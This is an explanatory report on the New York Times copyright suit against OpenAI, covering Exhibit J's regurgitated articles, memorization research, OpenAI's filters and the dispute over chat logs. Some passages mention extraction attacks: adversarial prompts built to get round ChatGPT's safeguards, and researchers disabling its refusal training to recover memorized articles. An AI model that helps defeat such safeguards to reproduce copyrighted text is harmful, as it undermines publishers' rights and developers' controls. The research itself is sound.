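# New York Times v. OpenAI: the regurgitation exhibit and the argument over memorization

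## What does the exhibit show, and how was it made?

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times Company sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) accused both companies of copying millions of the newspaper's articles without permission and building competing products from them. The suit was filed in the federal court for the Southern District of New York after months of negotiations had produced no agreement. The newspaper's law firms, Susman Godfrey and Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck, attached a 127-page document, Exhibit J, titled "One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times". GPT-4 was then the most capable model behind ChatGPT.

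The defendants rely on fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, based on four factors that a judge weighs. The court now handles the case together with those of four other news publishers (the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis), and these News Plaintiffs claim copyright in more than 10.8 million articles. In September 2026, the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all put their arguments for summary judgment to the judge, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). A judge may grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial, when no material fact is in genuine dispute. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November.

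A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. ChatGPT starts with the text the user supplies, called the prompt, and builds an answer by adding each predicted word to the text and using the longer text to predict the next one. The predictions depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. The Times put the count for GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion, an outside estimate, since OpenAI had released little about the model.

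Training sets a model's weights. A computer works through an enormous collection of documents, hides a word, has the model guess it, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a news story. But training reinforces any correct guess, including those the model makes by learning to continue the opening of a particular article, word after word, with the rest of that article. A model has memorized a training text if someone can recover a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Regurgitation is the output of such a copy. In Exhibit J, the Times presents examples of regurgitation to try to prove memorization.

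### How the entries work

The New York Times (2023) describes its method in half a page. Each entry uses one article, split in two. GPT-4 receives the first part as its prompt and writes a continuation. The entry shows that continuation beside the article's real second part, with identical wording in red, and lists the article's web address and copyright registration number.

This kind of prompt, called a prefix prompt, is just the opening of the article, with no question or instruction. It often stops mid-sentence, so a next-word predictor will most naturally continue the text.

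Example 3 shows the procedure most clearly. The article, from June 2020, reported an American intelligence finding that Russia had offered Afghan militants bounties for killing coalition troops. The prompt is 21 words long, counting the dateline and treating hyphenated words as one, and it stops just before the word "forces". GPT-4 replied with 178 words. The only difference in wording from the article comes after the first 153, where GPT-4 wrote "a demand it stop" instead of "a demand that it stop".

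The prompts vary in length. Example 5, on the facial recognition company Clearview AI, has a seven-word prompt. Example 1, on Apple's overseas factories, uses about 240 words, and Example 2, on the loans that ruined New York taxi drivers, uses about 300.

The match is not always exact. In Example 1, GPT-4 gets a phrase wrong at the start, but within a line it begins to match the article and then reproduces it for more than 300 words. In Example 2, it leaves out a passage about the $855 million that the city made from taxi medallions. In Example 4, about the arrival of Asian giant hornets in Washington State, it stays close to the article until the words "On a cold morning in early December". The article then describes a man who steps onto his porch and finds a dead hornet, while GPT-4 describes two dozen scientists meeting in an office building in Olympia.

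These slips support the Times's reading. A program that had fetched the page from the web would be unlikely to drop a "that" or change the story's location to Olympia. A model that rebuilds the text one likely word at a time would make such mistakes, as would a person reciting from an imperfect memory.

The exhibit does not describe the experiment that produced its examples. Its introduction names GPT-4 but not the version, and does not specify whether the prompts went through ChatGPT or the API, the interface that lets programmers use OpenAI's models directly. It also omits the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. Several outputs end mid-sentence or even mid-word, which suggests a cap on length, but the introduction mentions none.

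More importantly, the Times does not explain how it chose the articles or say how many prompts failed. The exhibit therefore shows that the model reproduced text from at least these hundred articles, but it cannot be used to calculate how often this happens. Researchers have since tested the exhibit's articles themselves, but the exhibit alone does not show whether a randomly chosen Times article would behave like Example 3.

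The procedure soon became difficult to repeat on ChatGPT. *How did the New York Times figure out the glitch in GPT-4*, posted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World the day after the filing, reports that ChatGPT no longer completed articles when given part of their text. The post treats the earlier behaviour as a glitch that OpenAI had removed. This was one person's informal test of the consumer product, and it shows only that ChatGPT had stopped reproducing the text in response to such prompts. The model's weights may still have held it.

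### Recited articles and fetched articles

The complaint itself contains further examples, of two sorts that are easy to confuse.

In some examples, a user talks to ChatGPT in ordinary sentences. One user complains of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", the New York Times's 2012 feature on an avalanche, and asks for its first paragraph. ChatGPT supplies a long passage, much of it word for word. Another asks for the opening of Pete Wells's harsh 2012 review of a restaurant owned by the television cook Guy Fieri, then keeps asking for the next sentence. ChatGPT answers with real sentences from the review but in the wrong order, jumping to one from much later and then back. The Times presents both conversations as recitation from memory. They matter because the user typed none of the article's text, whereas every prompt in Exhibit J includes some.

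In the others, the chatbot looks the article up. Microsoft's Bing Chat and ChatGPT's "Browse with Bing" feature used grounding, in which the software fetched web pages relevant to the user's question and put their text in the prompt, and the model wrote its answer from that text. One Bing Chat answer quotes at length from an October 2023 article about what Hamas knew of Israel's military. The Times points out that the article appeared after April 2023, when the training data for OpenAI's latest model ended, so the model cannot have memorized it. Such copying may infringe copyright, but it is not evidence of what the weights contain. Exhibit J is, because its prompts call for no search and nearly all of its titles concern events of 2020 and the first half of 2021, well before the cutoff.

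### What the Times builds on the exhibit

The Times draws two separate claims of infringement from memorization.

The Times's claim about outputs is that when ChatGPT shows a user a near-verbatim passage of an article, OpenAI displays and distributes a copy of it, just as it would by posting the passage on a website. The Times illustrates this in its complaint with the conversations about "Snow Fall" and the restaurant review.

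The other claim, which begins at paragraph 98, is about the model. The Times argues that if GPT-4 can produce the text of an article on request, it has a copy of that article "encoded into" its weights, and that this copy infringes even if nobody asks for it. The Times also argues that OpenAI and Microsoft therefore make new copies whenever they store or reproduce the model on Microsoft's computers. It pleads that last step "on information and belief", the phrase used for an allegation that a party expects to prove later.

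Both claims are separate from a third, simpler one, that OpenAI copied the articles when it assembled its training data. Exhibit J is also relevant to this third claim, because a model could hardly reproduce an article it had never processed.

The Times also alleges, again on information and belief, that the hundred articles in the exhibit represent "a small fraction" of the works that the weights hold. ChatGPT Is Eating the World calculated that, at $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, the hundred articles alone could bring at most $15 million in statutory damages, while a million works would bring $150 billion. So the exhibit is valuable to the Times mostly as evidence about articles outside it.

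### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI first responded in public, with a blog post of 8 January 2024 titled "OpenAI and journalism". In it, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug", which the News Plaintiffs (2026) later quoted against it in a motion for sanctions. OpenAI also wrote that the articles in question were years old and had spread across many other websites, and that the Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts or picked its examples from many attempts.

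OpenAI was sharper in the motion to dismiss that followed in February. The company placed regurgitation and hallucination (the invention of false statements) under the heading "Two Fringe Behaviors". It alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results in Exhibit J. On its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which has entries up to autumn 2026, OpenAI still accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts "to manufacture forced regurgitation".

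In its March 2024 brief opposing the motion, the Times called the hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had only given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of Times articles, and that it had to search for copies this way because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on.

OpenAI's objections are of unequal weight, and they do not all attack the same thing.

By calling regurgitation a rare bug, OpenAI accepts that it happens. The Times's "small fraction" allegation concerns how many articles the weights hold, while OpenAI's claim concerns how often users see them, so both could be true. The parties have since argued over frequency using records of real conversations. OpenAI (2025) traced the dispute over 20 million of those conversations to the allegation that cites Exhibit J. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026),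 the company says that its expert found 24 verbatim regurgitations among them.

Each side is partly right about the facts behind the claim that the prompts were manipulated. "The first few words or sentences" fairly describes the prompts in Examples 3 and 5, but is less fair to Example 2, where GPT-4 received about a dozen sentences. Few readers would type any of this into a chatbot, since someone who has the first 300 words of an article usually has the rest. This is a good argument that the exhibit does not show ordinary use, but a weak one against memorization, because the prompt for Example 3 does not contain the 178 words that the model returned. Even if the Times had added an instruction to recite and left it out of the exhibit, the instruction could not have supplied those words.

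Luck does not explain the exhibit, although the charge of many attempts looks more serious because enough tries can produce unlikely results. Suppose a model had never seen the article in Example 3 but could still guess each next word correctly nine times in ten, which is very generous. The chance of 153 correct guesses in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 153, or about one in ten million. With 50,000 attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would be about one in 200 for just one of the hundred entries. If the model guessed correctly half the time, the chance per attempt would be about one in 10 to the power of 46, and no feasible number of attempts would be enough.

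The number of attempts matters a great deal for estimating how often regurgitation occurs, though. If the Times ran 20,000 prompts and kept a hundred results, one prompt in 200 yielded an entry. Even that figure could mislead, because a consultant might have tried the same article many times with prompts of different lengths, or found more than a hundred successes and printed the best. Converting "tens of thousands" of attempts into a rate would require knowing how many different articles they covered, and neither side has made that number public.

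OpenAI's objection that the articles are old and appeared on many websites offers an explanation of why GPT-4 memorized them, since a model is more likely to memorize a text that occurs many times in its training data. OpenAI is right about the articles' age. If it is also right that they had spread widely, the exhibit is weaker evidence about obscure articles that appeared only once, on the Times's own site. That would weaken the inference from a hundred articles to millions, but the exhibit would still show that GPT-4 memorized the hundred.

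The complaint also describes a source of repetition that OpenAI controlled. The New York Times cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-3, an earlier model. OpenAI drew 22 per cent of that model's training text from WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, although WebText2 made up less than 4 per cent of the available material. As a result, training went through WebText2 about 2.9 times, compared with 0.44 times for the much larger general crawl of the web. The Times accounts for 209,707 web addresses, or 1.23 per cent of the sources, in a public reconstruction of WebText2. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a similar mixture, which it has not disclosed, training would have gone through some Times articles several times even if no other website had copied them.

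So none of the four objections gives much reason to doubt that GPT-4 had memorized long passages of the articles in Exhibit J. Together, though, they give good reason not to use the exhibit to estimate what share of the Times's archive the model had memorized or how often ChatGPT's users see regurgitated text. How rarely ordinary users see such text bears directly on the Times's claim about outputs, but its claim that the model contains copies doesn't depend on any customer having seen one.

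### The records behind the exhibit

The News Plaintiffs state in a July 2026 motion that, shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API output logs, which record what users typed and what the models answered, for the examples in Exhibit J. They cite January 2025 testimony by an OpenAI witness, but the passage describing it is blacked out in the public version of the brief. They mention the search to argue that OpenAI could examine its logs when it wished to, although it had told the court that its existing tools could not do such searches. This is the plaintiffs' account, and the motion asks the court to sanction OpenAI.

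If the account is accurate, the Times's prompts probably went through the API, since that is where OpenAI looked for them, and the blogger who used ChatGPT would have been testing a different product. The account would also explain how OpenAI could refer to tens of thousands of attempts only two months into the case. The same motion also alleges that OpenAI has since destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, the Times may well have the best surviving record of the failed attempts, apart from whatever OpenAI's search turned up.

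Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported on 4 March that OpenAI had asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who oversees the exchange of evidence, to let it question under oath the expert consultant who worked on Exhibit J for the Times. OpenAI also wanted her to order the plaintiffs to produce the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. The exhibit already prints a hundred of each, so the new information would be the prompts that failed, the settings, and the articles that the consultant tried and dropped. These would show how often the attempts succeeded. A low success rate would support OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is a fringe behaviour, while a high one would support the Times's claim that the hundred articles are only a small part of what GPT-4 retained. Published accounts of the dispute do not report how Judge Wang ruled.

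## Why do language models memorize text, and how common is it?

A model memorizes text during training, before anyone prompts it. OpenAI described the process in its September 2026 brief in the parallel case brought by book authors. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In OpenAI's example, "drink red wine with" might lead to "chicken" at 35 per cent and "beef" at 20 per cent. Each adjustment of the weights then raises the probability of the token that actually follows in the training text.

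When training documents continue similar text in different ways, the adjustments partly cancel out. For example, some texts pair red wine with chicken and others with beef, so the model learns probabilities that roughly match how often each occurs. But a passage of a few hundred words from a particular news article occurs nowhere else, so only one word ever follows it. Each time the article comes up in training, the adjustments raise that word's probability. If this happens often enough, the model gives that word nearly all the probability, and does the same for each word after it, so it can reproduce the article.

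OpenAI writes in its brief that the model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining", the main stage of training. This is a fair description of a single training step, which changes the weights only slightly, but many small changes can add up to a stored passage. OpenAI accepts as much a few pages later, where it explains that pretraining does not distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) responds to the defence that models learn only "patterns" by arguing that a pattern can be as general as a rule of grammar or as specific as the order of the words in one novel.

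Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization, since each extra copy of an article pushes the weights towards the same words. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an experiment by Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues with a model similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Removing duplicates from the training data cut the memorization rate from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Larger models also memorize more, because they have more weights in which to store detail. A longer prompt makes a memorized text easier to recover, though it doesn't change what the weights hold, because 300 words usually fit only one article while many could begin with the same seven.

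### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay because lawyers on both sides were using "memorization" to mean different things. They treat memorization as a property of the model's weights, and regurgitation as an event in which the model outputs a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user causes on purpose. Any regurgitation therefore shows memorization, but a model may have memorized text that no known prompt makes it output.

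OpenAI's usage is narrower. Its brief uses "memorization" to mean the encoding of specific sequences that recur in the training data, such as the Gettysburg Address or a much-quoted passage from an article. Regurgitation occurs when someone gives the model the opening of such a passage, "typically using customized settings", and has it write the rest. Cooper and Grimmelmann would call that extraction. OpenAI's wording makes regurgitation sound as if it happens only when a user tries to cause it, although OpenAI also applies the word to matches its expert found in ordinary users' chats.

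The economist Tyler Cowen went further a few days after the Times sued, joking that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article if you measure it precisely enough and translate the measurements into English. On this view, the text comes from the prompt, not the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the whole article. A program that repeats its prompt can likewise "produce" any text, which proves nothing about the program. Exhibit J is different because GPT-4 supplied words that were not in the prompt, and because no prompt of this kind will draw out an article that the model never processed.

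A match must also be long enough to rule out coincidence. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

### Can a passage appear, and how often does it?

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measure memorization as a probability. The chance that a model continues a prompt with one exact passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

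P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small differences in the probability a model gives each correct token greatly change how often it reproduces a passage. At 0.99 per token, a 50-token passage appears in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, of tries. At 0.9, it appears in only about 0.5 per cent, and a user would need about 135 tries for an even chance of seeing it once. Longer passages appear less often at the same probability per token. The exact 153-word run in Example 3 of Exhibit J is roughly 207 tokens long, and at 0.99 per token it would appear in about one try in eight.

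So a passage may be extractable and still rarely appear. How often it appears also depends on the software's settings. If the software always takes the most probable token instead of choosing at random, a passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 appears every time, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare a model to a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time, although the record is always in the machine.

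A probability of half a per cent is too high to be explained by luck. Cooper and colleagues ran the same calculation on a novel published after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Excluding the copyright notice and famous quotations, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion. The researchers count a passage as extracted only if its probability is at least one in 1,000, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. That threshold is cautious as a test of whether the model has memorized a passage, but much too low to show that users are likely to see it.

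Published memorization rates depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a test in which Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried to extract emails from the energy company Enron out of Pythia, a small open model that had been trained on them. The researchers extracted 1.3 per cent of the passages when they took only the model's most probable continuation, and 9 per cent when they allowed for many random tries.

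### A test of the exhibit's articles

Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) tested the exhibit in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*. They collected 99 of its hundred articles, 100 arbitrary Times articles published by 27 December 2022, and 90 articles from July 2024 or later. The models had probably processed the second group in training but could not have processed the third, which served as the control because any match with it must come from names, stock phrases or chance. The researchers tried three prompting methods on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral.

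The researchers compared each output with the real article in five ways. Their main measure was the longest unbroken run of identical characters. The others were the longest run with gaps allowed, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, the overlap in short word sequences, and the similarity in meaning. The table gives the main measure for GPT-4, with ranges across the three methods, and the share of answers they excluded because GPT-4 refused or a filter blocked its output.

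| Times articles | Longest identical run (average) | Answers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit J | 56–70 characters | 52–69% |
| Arbitrary, probably in the training data | 31–33 characters | 3–4% |
| New, not in the training data | 27–29 characters | 0–1% |

The exhibit's articles gave runs about twice as long as the others. The arbitrary articles did barely better than articles that GPT-4 had never seen, and no better on the measure of meaning. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the Times's examples do not represent its articles in general, and the results support this, at least for GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it in 2024.

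Even so, 70 characters is only about a dozen words. The researchers could not reproduce the near-exact matches of some 2,000 characters that the Times had reported. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the model, or that the Times had used an instruction or a randomness setting that the exhibit leaves out. Their averages also exclude answers that ended in a refusal or a block, which were probably the strongest cases. The researchers made the same kinds of request for every set, but more than half of GPT-4's answers about the exhibit's articles ended this way, most likely because GPT-4 often began to produce the real text and the filter stopped it.

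The sample of arbitrary articles is also too small to settle the Times's allegation that the hundred examples in the exhibit are "a small fraction" of what GPT-4 memorized. If the model had memorized one article in a hundred as thoroughly as Example 3, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At that rate, GPT-4 would have memorized 108,000 of the 10.8 million articles in the case.

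OpenAI's models reproduced less than those of the other three companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus reproduced more of the arbitrary articles than GPT-4 reproduced of the articles in the exhibit. Freeman and colleagues attribute the lower reproduction by OpenAI's models to the company's filtering, so the difference does not show that GPT-4's weights contain less memorized text. They also found that memorization of the exhibit's articles rose steeply in models with more than 100 billion weights.

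Freeman and colleagues found the longest matches with prompts of about 100 to 200 tokens, and matches got shorter as prompts grew beyond that. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, recovered more text as they lengthened the prompt to 800 tokens, though the gains shrank. The results may differ because Freeman and colleagues used chat models, which developers train to hold a conversation, while Cooper and colleagues used models that only continue the text they receive.

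### Low averages and whole books

These tests build on work from the early 2020s, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the openings of training texts and checked whether the models reproduced the words that followed exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite the Carlini group's estimate that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training data. But copyright cases are about particular works, and an average doesn't show how much of each work a model memorized.

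Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages covering 43 per cent of *Harry Potter* had at least an even chance of appearing word for word, and passages covering 91 per cent had at least a one in 100 chance. The researchers then had the model write out nearly the whole book from its first few words.

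The share was far lower for most of the books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta, it was under 0.4 per cent at the same one-in-100 threshold. Larger models usually memorize more, but Pythia 12B, with about a sixth as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, was more likely to reproduce some of this book's passages. Popularity probably explains much of the contrast between the two novels, since people quote and copy a famous book more often, but Cooper and colleagues write that it is not fully understood why models memorize some texts and not others.

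An AI company can therefore truthfully report a very low average rate of memorization for a model that has memorized an entire book. Plaintiffs also cannot treat one memorized book as evidence about the rest of a catalogue.

Commercial models can memorize books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered 97.5 per cent of one book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the longest continuous near-verbatim stretch was 9,070 words for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude, 6,337 for xAI's Grok 3 and 821 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers recovered only about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, or 1.3 per cent of the book. These figures show what a determined researcher could recover from well-known novels, and they are a poor guide to news articles, most of which circulate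 far less.

Some higher figures are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that modified commercial models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of some books. Cooper examined the paper after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing it in copyright cases. The paper counted any run of five matching words and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book, so a phrase such as "two cups on the table" would count, though any fluent writer might produce it. Cooper adds that the prompts themselves could leak phrases from the book, and that the paper lacks a control to show how many matches arise without memorization. These flaws do not affect the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words and which Cooper accepts as genuine.

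### OpenAI's countermeasures

No developer would want to remove memorization completely. A model that can list the fifty American states has memorized the list, and Cooper and Grimmelmann describe suggestive evidence that models need some memorization to perform well on new text. OpenAI says it tries to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted passages, and its brief lists four methods.

Two of OpenAI's measures act during training and can reduce how much text the model's weights store. The first is removing duplicates from the training data, which OpenAI says it has done since at least 2019. It extended the search to near-identical copies for GPT-3, and later to long phrases that recur in different documents, such as passages quoted in many book reviews. The second is adjusting the training process. OpenAI avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has gone through the whole training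 set, and it uses standard techniques (dropout and weight decay) that discourage the model from relying on quirks of individual documents.

OpenAI's choice of data can make both methods less effective. According to figures the Times cites, GPT-3's training went through the WebText2 collection about 2.9 times. Removing duplicates from a collection does not prevent this repetition. The rule about reusing excerpts does not prevent it either, if OpenAI applies the rule to each collection separately.

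The other two methods leave the memorized text in place and make it harder to see. After pretraining, OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. This training changes the weights but doesn't necessarily erase the memorized text. Cooper describes work by Javi Rando and Florian Tramèr, who disabled the tendency to refuse in a version of ChatGPT and recovered pieces of Times articles that had remained in its weights.

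The last method is a Bloom filter, which checks text as the model produces it. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a list that can show that a sequence of words is definitely not on the list or that it probably is, without storing the words themselves. Checking every output against trillions of words of training data would be impractical, so OpenAI filled the list with sequences that its own tests found the models were likely to regurgitate.

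The filter can therefore miss memorized text that those tests did not find. Freeman and colleagues found that it blocked many of the exhibit's articles but not a Times article about Israel's Covid vaccinations. They call the filter an implicit admission that the model reproduces copyrighted text. OpenAI's account of how it built the list supports their general claim, but a single block is weaker evidence of memorization, because the filter also stops a model from repeating an article the user has just pasted in.

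Refusals and filters are also much quicker to change than what a model has memorized. If ChatGPT did stop completing Times articles around the time of the lawsuit, as the blogger's test suggested, a refusal or filter is the likely reason. Removing the articles from GPT-4's weights would probably have required retraining the model.

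## How often did ChatGPT reproduce articles for its users?

The most direct evidence of what ChatGPT's users saw is the record of their conversations, because the output depended on what they asked as well as on the model and its filters. Both sides' experts searched such records and also prompted the models themselves. The table takes both sides' results from OpenAI's summary judgment brief of 4 September, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), so even the plaintiffs' figures are given as their opponent reports them. The models at issue range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the results don't describe current models.

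| Whose experts | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim instances (0.00012%) |
| The Times and the Daily News group | ChatGPT conversations | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | ChatGPT conversations | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | ChatGPT conversations | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | ChatGPT conversations | 0.000002% |
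| OpenAI | Over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly selected articles | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 randomly selected articles | 2.3% of the text, on average |
| The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Part of the text of under 2.6% of their asserted works; under 4.4% of each such work, on average |

### What the rates measure

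The two sides barely disagree about how often ChatGPT reproduced articles in real conversations. Each publisher's expert presumably looked for that publisher's articles, so it makes sense to add the plaintiffs' four rates. The total is 0.00014 per cent, slightly more than OpenAI's own figure. The experts cannot all have searched the same logs, because 0.000002 per cent of 20 million is less than half a conversation. Elsewhere in the brief, OpenAI counts 68 alleged regurgitations in the parties' opening expert reports, across 108 million conversations. Its expert concluded that the source of the text would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68.

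Twenty-four instances in 20 million conversations is about one in 830,000, or 1,200 per billion. Judge Wang put the number of consumer conversations that OpenAI had kept "in the tens of billions", according to MediaPost. At that rate, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 instances. Chance also affects the estimate because the count is so small. Even a perfectly random sample with 24 instances would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 770 to 1,800 per billion.

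These rates cover conversations of every kind, including requests for recipes and computer code. They don't measure how often someone who asked for an article got one. OpenAI had argued that the publishers conceded at least 99.99 per cent of the logs were irrelevant, but Judge Wang said they had made no such concession. If the figure is right, at most 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant to the case, and at least one in 83 of those contained a verbatim copy.

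The longest copies that OpenAI reports were short, at 29 and 43 words. Researchers usually require about 37 words to rule out coincidence. OpenAI cites the 29-word passage right after the Center for Investigative Reporting's rate and the 43-word passage right after Ziff Davis's, so these may be the longest for those two publishers only. In that case, OpenAI has not stated the length of the longest copy from the Times.

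The experiments measure what a model produces when someone sets out to test it, not how often users received articles. OpenAI's first experiment collected about 96 outputs for each of its 710 articles and found nothing. By the usual statistical standard, zero in 710 is still consistent with the test reproducing up to about one article in 240, or some 45,000 of the 10.8 million. In the second experiment, the expert used about 500 adversarial prompts per article, designed to get round the model's safeguards. The average of 2.3 per cent could mean that the model reproduced a sentence from every article, or that it reproduced 44 per cent of one article and none of the other eighteen.

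The plaintiffs' experiments were far larger, and they mainly report results as a share of articles. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 works, according to PPC Land. If the 2.6 per cent held for those, the experts would have recovered some text from about 157,000 Times articles. That number is a ceiling because OpenAI says "less than" 2.6 per cent, though the Times's own share may differ from the combined figure for the three groups. PPC Land also reports that the plaintiffs' experts say that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works were in the training data. If the same proportion applied to these three groups, the experts would have recovered text from about 4.5 per cent of the articles that the models could have memorized.

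The Times may be right that the hundred articles in Exhibit J are a small fraction of those from which GPT models can reproduce text. But on average, the models reproduced only 4.4 per cent of an article in this larger group, or about 35 words of an 800-word story.

### Why the exhibit shows so much more

Exhibit J has runs of more than 150 matching words, and some of more than 300. Much of the gap between these runs and the experts' averages comes from the choice of articles, because the exhibit includes only successes, while the averages include articles that yielded almost nothing.

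Most of the archive is also much older than the articles in the exhibit. OpenAI states that over 95 per cent of the Times's asserted works appeared before November 2015 and two-thirds before 1981, and gives the sports results of 13 July 1941 as an example. If its expert drew the 710 articles evenly from all 10.8 million, about 400 came from the Times, and only about 20 of those were published after November 2015. Nearly all of the exhibit's articles date from 2020 and 2021, when readers could link to them and other sites could copy them immediately. OpenAI's result of zero is therefore good evidence about the archive as a whole, but it shows little about recent, widely shared journalism.

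The Times probably made its exhibit through the API, while the 20 million conversations come from consumer ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the order did not affect API customers or business accounts, so the sample leaves out the product in which prefix prompts work best. Access explains only part of the difference, because the plaintiffs' experts also used API settings, along with models that OpenAI had never released, and still recovered little from most articles.

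Timing and filters might also have lowered the count. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, and ChatGPT seems to have stopped completing Times articles by the end of 2023. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced its output filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Added to the 20 million, they make 108 million, the number of conversations that yielded the 68 alleged regurgitations. If the experts searched both sets, ordinary users rarely obtained long passages even without the filter, most likely because few of them typed in the opening of an article.

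The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. OpenAI's figure is for "verbatim" text, and an exact rule ends a match at the first differing word. Under that rule, Example 3 in the exhibit would count as 153 words instead of 178, because GPT-4 dropped a "that". A verbatim count also excludes close summaries, which the Times complains of too. To prove that OpenAI's training data contains a given article, the Times and the Daily News group use a looser test. PPC Land reports that they require 80 per cent of the article's three-word sequences to appear in OpenAI's copy, and one shared run of 16 words. A 16-word minimum for chatbot answers would include many passages that researchers discard as too short, such as ordinary quotations from public figures.

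### The fight over the 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs respond to the low rates mainly by arguing that OpenAI spoiled the sample. According to the News Plaintiffs, they first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI objected to the engineering cost and proposed 20 million. (OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion.) The plaintiffs accepted the smaller number as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole set and offered instead to search it for conversations involving the publishers.

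Judge Wang rejected that offer and ordered full production in November 2025. OpenAI (2025) objected that she had given too little weight to its users' privacy and that disclosure on this scale was out of all proportion to the case's needs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, upheld her orders in January 2026. He found them neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law.

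By then OpenAI had delivered the conversations. To remove personal details, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in them, roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing on 15 January, Judge Wang called the result "unusable". A week later, with one week left before the deadline for gathering facts, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. The plaintiffs say the new version still masks some of their names and web addresses.

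Redaction could hide some copies from the count and make others look shorter than they were, because news articles are full of names and a search for identical words breaks off wherever a mask replaces one. OpenAI says its expert searched the logs "produced in this case", which suggests that he worked with redacted text, but it doesn't say which version he used or whether he allowed for the masks.

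The plaintiffs also object that OpenAI replaced about 10 per cent of the conversations they had selected. They say it replaced over a million because of continued deletions and 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Those figures add up to 10 per cent only if the first is closer to 1.3 million.

The replacements probably affect the rate less than the redactions do. If two million lost conversations had contained regurgitated text ten times as often as the rest, they would have added about 24 instances, doubling the rate to roughly one in 400,000. The plaintiffs' stronger complaint is that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. That complaint concerns grounding and has little to do with what the models had memorized.

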